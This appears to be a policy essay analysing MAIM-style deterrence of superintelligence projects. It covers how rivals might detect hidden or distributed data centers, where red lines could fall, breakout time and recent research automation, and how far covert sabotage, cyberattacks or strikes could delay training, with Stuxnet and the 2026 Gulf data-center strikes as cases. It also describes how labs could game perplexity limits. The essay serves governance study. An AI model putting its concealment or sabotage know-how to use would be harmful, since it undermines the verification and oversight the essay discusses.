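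None of the outside measurements reliably shows whether a data center is training models or serving customers, since both use the same chips and produce heat. The distinction matters less for an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs would carry out research, because much of that work would be running finished models. It could look like a busy chatbot service from outside.

### Spying on companies

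A rival needs people or documents inside a company to learn what models it is training and how well they work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore make espionage part of MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. Andrew Lohn (2026) testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to regard hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology.

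A foreign government could learn a lot about a company's plans from its internal messages, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that well-resourced states can easily obtain the labs' information. But messages alone might not prove that a particular training run was under way.

China probably learns more from espionage than the United States does. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that American labs are easier to penetrate, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. The United States learns something from the many models that Chinese companies publish, but these reveal only finished work.

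*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that MAIM also requires labs to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to see their progress.

### Hidden sites

The chance of finding a secret data center depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what an observer could still recognize as a site shrinks, assuming that nobody is trying to conceal it:

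| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Infeasible |

A 10 MW data center needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a bank of cooling towers beside it would be conspicuous. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin, however, because it comes from a single image classifier. The classifier, built by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer, identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level.

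Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that much, so a state might be able to power such a site without the grid. Techniques for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other excavations.

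Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run a smaller project under the sea, training on 100,000 H100 equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction, especially if inspectors were also tracking supplies. Once the site was running, water would hide its heat unless the sea was very shallow or calm, and underwater microphones would be more useful. A mine or an excavated cavern would be easier to maintain, and the builders could pass the work off as mining or civil engineering.

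These positions are compatible, because a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents has only about 9 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Such a site would match the largest known site of late summer 2024, and at 40 percent of peak speed it could perform about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A state could plausibly hide a data center that would have been at the frontier two years ago, but it would need better methods to compete with rivals working in the open.

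None of these studies gives a probability of detection. Much would depend on whether anyone talked, since a large secret site needs builders, engineers and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests combining infrared images with suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts, then inspecting suspicious sites. A rival without inspection rights would have to rely on spies instead of inspectors.

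### Training across many sites

Developers could also divide a project among many data centers. Distance between sites matters less with newer methods, which let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing updates. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described one such method from Google DeepMind, whose researchers hoped that developers would eventually train collections of small models on varied hardware around the world. Clark expected this to happen by default, even though it would complicate policies that try to control AI.

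Large companies already train models across several big sites, and OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes Google as the master of the technique. The buildings remain visible, but an observer can no longer assume that the largest one limits the size of a training run, and can't tell from photographs which sites are working together.

There is much less evidence for frontier training on small, scattered sites. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data-center services company Introl, describes a Chinese network that opened in December 2025 and links 40 cities. The network's operators claim it is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. That claim warrants caution because a network can run many separate jobs efficiently without being able to train one frontier model across all its sites.

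Splitting a project as large as Colossus 2 into sites of fewer than 10,000 H100 equivalents each would also take more than 110 sites, all with staff, power and fast connections. A project with 100,000 H100 equivalents would need only about ten, which seems much easier to conceal. Developers still seem to find concentration worthwhile, since Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

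### Arnold's four problems

Arnold supports the aim of MAIM but argues that its proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. The first of four problems Arnold raises is that chips, compute and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because a developer can also advance through better algorithms, model designs or use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which required much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Its developers attributed this partly to algorithmic advances. The release surprised senior American officials and many AI developers, and Arnold takes this as a sign that counting hardware is not enough.

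DeepSeek R1 is good evidence that a rival can be closer to the leading developers than one would expect from its hardware. It is weaker evidence that a rival could reach superintelligence unseen, because R1 narrowed a gap with American models rather than opening a large lead, and DeepSeek was a known company that published its work. Better algorithms also help developers with many chips, so hardware is still a useful, though incomplete, guide to a rival's capabilities.

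The second problem is that a breakthrough might come and go before a rival had noticed it, confirmed it and decided what to do. Arnold doubts that espionage and future verification tools could keep up with a very fast advance. A government that feared acting too late might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

Third, many organizations are developing AI at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, plus several in Europe, and many have more than one site. An intelligence service would have to watch them all. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted verification will help once development becomes less centralized, but Arnold objects that these tools don't yet exist and may arrive too late.

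Observation can increase tension. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the means of building it, and the rival can't easily tell which the spy came for. States would also have a reason to spread false information understating their progress, to avoid sabotage. A rival that discovered the deception would have less reason to believe later assurances.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging states to communicate and allow checks. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals' projects easier to see. But MAIM requires better information than an ordinary race does, because states must use it to decide when to sabotage each other. Arnold recommends keeping the framework while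 watching a wider range of indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy.

### What an alarm is worth

Arnold describes a possible false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Such mistakes could start a war. If the activity a warning system is meant to detect is rare, false alarms can be common even when the system is fairly accurate.

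Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. The warning system raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases where the bid is real and 10 percent of cases where it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is correct:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30 percent

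In 1,000 such situations, 50 bids would be real. The system would catch 40 of them and raise 95 false alarms among the other 950 situations. If a government attacked at every alarm, about 70 percent of its attacks would be mistaken, and it would still miss ten real bids.

The chance that an alarm is right depends strongly on how likely a bid was beforehand. If the chance of a bid were 1 percent, an alarm would be right only about 7 percent of the time, and at 20 percent it would be right two-thirds of the time. If the chance were 5 percent, a government would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent to be 90 percent sure after one alarm.

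A second, equally accurate alarm from an independent source would raise the probability from 30 to 77 percent. But sources that all measure the same hardware are unlikely to be independent. In Arnold's example, satellite images of new buildings and records of chip purchases might both point to a bid for superintelligence, but the cloud service would explain both. A report from someone inside the project would be more valuable, unless the rival had planted it.

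## Which AI activity would trigger sabotage, and how much warning there would be

A government watching for a rival's attempt to build superintelligence needs a red line that defines what counts as an attempt. Three of the seven conditions for deterrence that David Abecassis set out for MIRI concern this line. A state must be unable to build superintelligence without crossing it, and the state's rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line the main weakness of MAIM.

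States will also be less willing to respect a line that forbids ordinary, profitable AI work. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Red line | Visible from outside? | Early enough? | Ordinary AI work forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Poorly | Doubtful | Little |
| Named dangerous capabilities | Poorly | Often too late, since the model already exists | A lot, because useful and dangerous skills overlap |
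| Size of a training run | Partly | Yes, but less so as methods improve | Many new frontier models |
| Concentration of chips | Well, for large sites | Yes | Large cloud and chatbot services |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Probably well | Yes, by years | Most growth in AI, and some other computing |

### Automated research and dangerous capabilities

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. This line would permit nearly all current uses of AI, including as an assistant to researchers. But a recursion would be hard to recognize from outside, so a rival would probably need a source inside the company. Abecassis also objects that this line is the last point at which a state could react. A company could have AIs writing commercial software one month and designing a weapon against nuclear arsenals soon afterward.

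A state could instead forbid particular capabilities. Abecassis notes that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical. Developers can't easily avoid these capabilities while making a model more capable overall, because a model that programs better will probably also be better at finding security flaws and at AI research.

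Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will do. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, published forecasts for that year. Within about two months, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information on which to base its predictions.

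Models can also improve a good deal after pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and add software that helps it work through long tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On an index of capabilities, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. A rival that tested a model right after pretraining and found it harmless could therefore be wrong a few months later.

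Two governments could also study the same models and disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line, because they used different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

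### Limits on hardware

A limit on the size of training runs would apply before a dangerous model existed. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a data center could supply, but not whether a single run is using all of it. A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁷ operations would allow a model that had once required 8 × 10²⁷.

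*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that compute alone is a good basis for limits, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Governments could lower the limit over time, as Yudkowsky proposed, but they would need to know how quickly their rivals' methods were improving. Such a limit might also miss much of a recursion, which involves running finished models as well as training new ones.

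Abecassis favors drawing the line earlier, when chips are concentrated in data centers or when advanced chips are fabricated. States would then deter the development of advanced AI altogether, rather than only its last and most dangerous steps. Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Large concentrations of chips are the easiest of these activities to see, but choosing a threshold is hard. A threshold of 100,000 H100 equivalents, the size of the largest site in late summer 2024, would force the owners of today's biggest sites to break them up, while one above the size of Colossus 2 would allow almost everything companies do today. States would also need to limit the number of sites, since developers can train one model across several.

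Chip fabrication would give the longest warning. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. But much of the production is in Taiwan, so a Chinese threat against chip plants could be hard to distinguish from a threat against Taiwan. Even if production stopped, companies would still have the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted.

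Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Plausibly, neither Washington nor Beijing yet thinks the danger justifies the risk. If so, an early red line would be easy to monitor, but a threat to enforce it would be hard to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if a recursion is too close to superintelligence to be a useful red line, inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines. According to the original paper, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand those inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't make a credible threat over a red line it can't monitor without inspections. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as property unrelated to AI, but Abecassis calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

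A state might avoid this circularity by combining red lines. It could demand an inspection of any very large new data center, and reserve sabotage for a refusal or for evidence of a recursion. The rival would still have to believe that refusing the inspection was dangerous.

### Gradual steps

Abecassis expects salami slicing on the way to superintelligence, with each step too small to provoke a response, and so do Wildeford and Delaney. Companies already use AI for part of their research, and they can automate the rest one task at a time. There may be no day on which a rival could say that recursive self-improvement had begun.

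In a simple model, AI takes over a fraction *f* of research work and does it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Share of work done by AI | Speedup | Time to make five years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 6 months |
| 99% | 100 times | 18 days |

On these assumptions, a company would gain a tenfold speedup while people still did a tenth of the work. It could truthfully say that its research was not fully automated and therefore had not crossed Hendrycks's line. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) similarly objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research might speed up before full automation.

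The model does not include the chips that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of these chips would reduce the speedup, probably most in the bottom row.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between crossing a red line and gaining an advantage that rivals can no longer undo. Abecassis wrote that some people find it plausible that a recursion would happen too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take "too fast" to mean days to weeks. They answer that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

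The disagreement is largely about how much research would speed up. Suppose superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress away when a recursion begins, and a rival needs three months to detect the recursion, confirm it and decide what to do. A tenfold speedup would leave the rival three months to act, but with a hundredfold speedup, superintelligence would arrive more than two months before the rival had decided.

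Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) offers a reason to expect the slower case. It considers a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Davidson now expects full automation sooner than before, because AI is already better at AI research than Davidson had realized and is improving faster. Research has sped up about twofold without a shortage of compute holding it back, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks. But a shortage could still appear later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion after full automation far from inevitable.

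That partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but governments could not safely plan on having months. Drawing the line earlier would help no matter which side is right about the recursion. For instance, a rival that objected to the construction of Colossus 2 would have had about 16 months' warning before the site approached a gigawatt.

### The pace of progress in 2026

Recent figures from OpenAI suggest how quickly warning time can shrink. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model reading a text predicts each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared, so a lower loss means better prediction.

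According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI follows the usual convention, the three models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old rate, but in only about five or six months at the new one. A rival that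 had planned around the old trend would have far less time than it thought.

The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and compute all at once. If so, people did most of the work and the jump was partly a catch-up.

Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. In a December note, METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much overall AI progress has accelerated. It is better evidence that one company's progress can change speed abruptly. Outsiders learned the details only because OpenAI published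 them.

### How far AI research is automated

METR also examined Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The estimate puts Anthropic near the top row of the table above, well short of a recursion.

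The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. AI agents were still too weak to help much at that point. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic got the same boost from the same technique about a year later.

Other evidence points to heavy but incomplete automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that it still implies individual researchers became more than twice as productive. Anthropic also says its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lag far behind them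 in choosing goals.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benchmarks can also make models look more independent than they are in practice. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based estimates exaggerate the length of the tasks that AI can complete by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google.

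These gaps suggest that nobody had crossed Hendrycks's line by November 2026, but they don't make the line easier to monitor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR says that even people at both organizations who had seen the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A spy who stole the same documents would have the same difficulty, without Anthropic's researchers to explain them.

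### Is a vague red line good enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require a precise line drawn in advance. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja add that tax law, which mostly avoids such vague terms, is particularly fragile.

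Vagueness also helps against salami slicing, because a state that has to guess where a line lies may stay further from it than one that knows exactly and can stop just short.

The cyber example has two weaknesses. Rivals may have had little to gain from blacking out the United States in peacetime, so deterrence may not explain their restraint. They can also easily stay far from the threshold, because attacking power grids is not part of ordinary business. AI companies, by contrast, move toward automated research simply by improving their products, and they would lose money by staying far from it.

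The legal comparison has a different problem: China and the United States have no court to decide whether an AI project was destabilizing. In law, judges decide after the event what was reasonable, and people gradually learn from their decisions what the word means. A person who guesses wrong usually faces a penalty, whereas a wrong guess about an AI project could start a war. Even American ambiguity over Taiwan is mostly about how the United States would respond, since everyone would recognize an invasion.

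Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They want states to start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through regular talks. If the talks fail, they say, a state can use an early act of sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM would work even if nobody knew who was responsible for the sabotage. An unexplained malfunction might slow a project down, but the developers would not learn from it that they had crossed a line. To make that clear, the saboteur would have to reveal its role and face any response. Vague threats may encourage general caution, but they do little to help a government decide whether a particular project can continue.

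### Could perplexity limits serve as a trigger?

OpenAI's loss figures were part of a proposal by Pachocki that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, and he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal on November 30. These limits were proposed for AI labs to adopt, not as triggers for sabotage by foreign governments.

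A perplexity limit of 0.70 would be a far more precise red line than a ban on "destabilizing" projects. It would also apply before a developer had finished turning the underlying model into a product.

A limit on pretraining loss would do much worse on the requirement that nobody can reach superintelligence without crossing the line. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they came almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

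oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives another example. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the capability index to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a cap on loss could push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that further training may already be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. They still consider a perplexity limit worthwhile for labs, because even an incomplete limit could slow progress and lead to better limits. A government deciding whether to attack would need a much more reliable indicator than perplexity.

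Labs could also manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Labs currently measure loss on their own code, and oaoage reports that outsiders can therefore compare only the trends, not the figures.

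A limit could even shorten breakout time. Larsen and colleagues expect labs to keep discovering better training methods that the limit would prevent them from using. A lab that later broke the limit could apply all those methods at once and catch up quickly, leaving its rivals less warning than if it had advanced steadily. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, though a foreign government would find that research much harder to observe than a data center.

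For now, published loss figures are more useful as a warning sign than as a red line. If governments began to treat them as grounds for attack, labs near the limit would probably stop publishing them.

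## How far sabotage could set an AI project back

A government that believed a rival had crossed its red line would still need a way to delay the rival's AI project long enough to matter. A week's delay would achieve little, while a year's might let the saboteur catch up or give both sides time to negotiate. The length of the delay depends on what the saboteur damages, how soon the developers notice and how quickly they can replace what they lost.

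### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options on an escalation ladder that runs from spying to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They do not estimate how long each step would delay a project, so the delays in this table are rough judgments based on past cases and simple arithmetic.

| Step | Effect on the project | Likely delay | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
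| Espionage | None directly | None | Often not |
| Covert sabotage | A worse model or a slower training run | Days to a few months | It would see poor results, but might not know why |
| Overt cyberattack | Outages, lost data, perhaps broken equipment | Days to weeks, or months if equipment breaks | Yes, but it might not know who was responsible |
| Strikes on data centers or power plants | Loss of buildings, chips or electricity | Months, possibly more than a year | Yes |
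| Broader hostilities | Damage to many data centers or to non-AI targets | Possibly years | Yes |

Espionage does not slow a project by itself, but a government can use it to learn which project to worry about. The paper places theft of model weights one step higher, alongside covert sabotage.

The dispute over covert sabotage is mainly about whether developers would catch it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so developers might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. David Abecassis replies in MIRI's essay that developers track a model's performance meticulously and could well notice a problem before the run ended. Both points are reasonable, so a saboteur's options are limited. A saboteur could pass off minor damage as bad luck, but it would barely delay the project, and ruining a whole run would lead developers to look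 for a cause. That search would take time, however, and a long series of small faults could add up.

An overt cyberattack gives up concealment for a larger effect. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a data center with links to the Russian military, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does*. A victim with backups elsewhere can restart once it has secured its systems, so such an attack usually only interrupts work unless it also breaks equipment.

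Hendrycks and colleagues call strikes on data centers "likely unnecessary," which assumes that cyberattacks would cause enough delay. If they didn't, a determined government would have to choose between giving up and using force. Abecassis notes that at the top of the escalation ladder, the threat changes from denial to punishment, because the saboteur is no longer only trying to make the AI project fail.

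### A worked example

Suppose an AI project needs six months with all its chips running, and an attack destroys 40 percent of them after three months. At 60 percent of the original speed, the remaining three months of work take five months (3 ÷ 0.6), so the project finishes two months late.

More generally, if a project has *r* months of work left and loses a fraction *f* of its chips, the delay is *r* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*). The formula assumes that speed is proportional to the number of chips and that work resumes at once. The answer changes a lot with the circumstances, even if the attack always comes after three months:

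| Circumstances | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The project loses 40% of its chips but has a recent copy of the model | 5 months | 2 months |
| Same loss, but spare chips make up half of it immediately | 3.75 months | 0.75 months |
| Same loss, but new chips make up all of it after two months | 3.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Same loss, and the last sound copy is a month old | 6.7 months | 3.7 months |
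| Same loss, and no copies survive | 10 months | 7 months |
| The project loses 80% of its chips but has a recent copy | 15 months | 12 months |

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If they lose the current version, they can return to the last copy and repeat perhaps a day's work. Copies help less when sabotage goes unnoticed, because the recent ones contain the damage too. In the example, a fault that nobody noticed for a month nearly doubles the delay. Losing every copy would be far worse, but a developer can prevent that fairly easily by storing copies at several sites.

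A developer that serves millions of customers could move some of the chips it uses to serve them to the damaged project and accept the lost revenue. If the project already used every chip the company had, as an intelligence recursion might, there would be none to move. Rebuilding helps only if it is quick, and in the basic case, chips that arrived after five months would be too late.

Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances counted only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. By the same formula, an attacker in this example would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips to cause that long a delay, or half of them if it attacked on the first day. It would also have to prevent the developer from finding replacements. Six months is about the lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney estimated for the United States, so the two-month delay in the basic case would still leave China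 behind.

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow AI development without stopping it. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a game in which cyberattacks, or even strikes, halted AI development. This is weak evidence, as Abecassis partly acknowledges, because the sample is small and a game's results depend on what its designers assume about sabotage.

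The arithmetic supports the argument better than the games do. If AI had sped up a project's research tenfold and repeated attacks kept 40 percent of its chips out of action, the project would still advance six times as fast as it did before the speedup. A rival without that speedup would keep falling behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence while states work out ways to check on each other, but they do not want the standoff to last for decades. A delay of a few months could be enough if governments were already close to an agreement. If they had not begun talks, the saboteur would probably have to attack again, and the victim would be expecting it.

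### Replacing chips

Forty percent of the chips at Colossus 2 would be about 176,000, less than 1 percent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. Plenty of possible replacements therefore exist, but other companies own and are using them. An American developer might rent some, and in an emergency the US government might order companies to share.

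A Chinese developer would have fewer ways to replace lost computing power, since China is already short of it and cannot freely buy the best foreign chips. The same percentage loss would therefore probably delay a Chinese project longer than an American one. The United States has more large sites exposed to attack, but it also has more computing power in reserve.

If renting failed, the developer would have to wait for new chips. That could take longer than repairing a building or restoring its power, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and other customers want them too. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories as possible targets of covert sabotage.

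Interrupting production at chip factories could cause the longest delay, which Hendrycks and Khoja estimate at months or years, because no amount of money would produce replacements. But it would not affect a training run that already had its chips, and it could hurt the saboteur's own AI companies if they bought from the same factories.

### Stuxnet and the 11 percent figure

Stuxnet, the main precedent for covert sabotage, was malicious software that apparently damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 or 2010. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet. Abecassis uses it to illustrate the limits of such attacks, saying it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

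Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about 11.5 percent of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) gives rounder figures from their follow-up study, 1,000 out of 9,000, or about 11.1 percent.

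These are percentages of the whole plant, though, and outsiders do not know how many centrifuges Stuxnet reached. The trouble was clearest in one section of 2,952 centrifuges. If Stuxnet reached only that section and caused all the losses, it destroyed about a third of the centrifuges there.

Other uncertainties suggest that Stuxnet may have done less damage. Up to 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year even without sabotage, so about 220 might have failed in any three months. Albright and colleagues inferred the link between the failures and Stuxnet from their timing and from details of the Stuxnet code, and did not rule out bad manufacturing as the cause.

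The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges failed, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. The follow-up study, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium. Similarly, an attack on an AI company could slow the addition of new chips without delaying the company's current model.

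Stuxnet may have done more harm to Iran's reserve of centrifuge materials. According to the same study, Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which left enough for another 2,000 to 5,000. Losing 1,000 more to sabotage would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. A country that could not easily buy AI chips would also find each attack harder to recover from than the last.

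Iran's public statements revealed little about the damage. Its president admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organization said staff had found the virus before it could do harm. According to CBS News, neither the United States nor Israel, which many experts suspected, admitted responsibility at the time.

Physical attacks on Iran's program did more damage, but their effect is also hard to measure. In April 2021 an explosion that many people attribute to Israel cut the power at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran then restricted international inspectors' access, so outsiders could see less of the program. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* described massive damage and a significant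 setback. American officials put the delay at about two years, but a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months. These estimates differed even though inspectors had studied Iran's program for years. A government that sabotaged a secretive AI company would probably know even less about how much time it had gained.

### The data-center strikes of 2026

On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike near it. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime.

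AWS reported structural damage, power disruption and water damage from firefighting, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). 404 Media counted about 60 cloud services down at first. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the outages spread to banks, payment systems and delivery apps.

Cloud companies divide each region into zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans failed because they relied on other zones in the same region.

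More attacks followed on both sides. A strike on March 11 hit the Tehran data center of Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. On April 1 Iran struck a telecommunications site in Bahrain that housed AWS equipment, and the next day it claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026).

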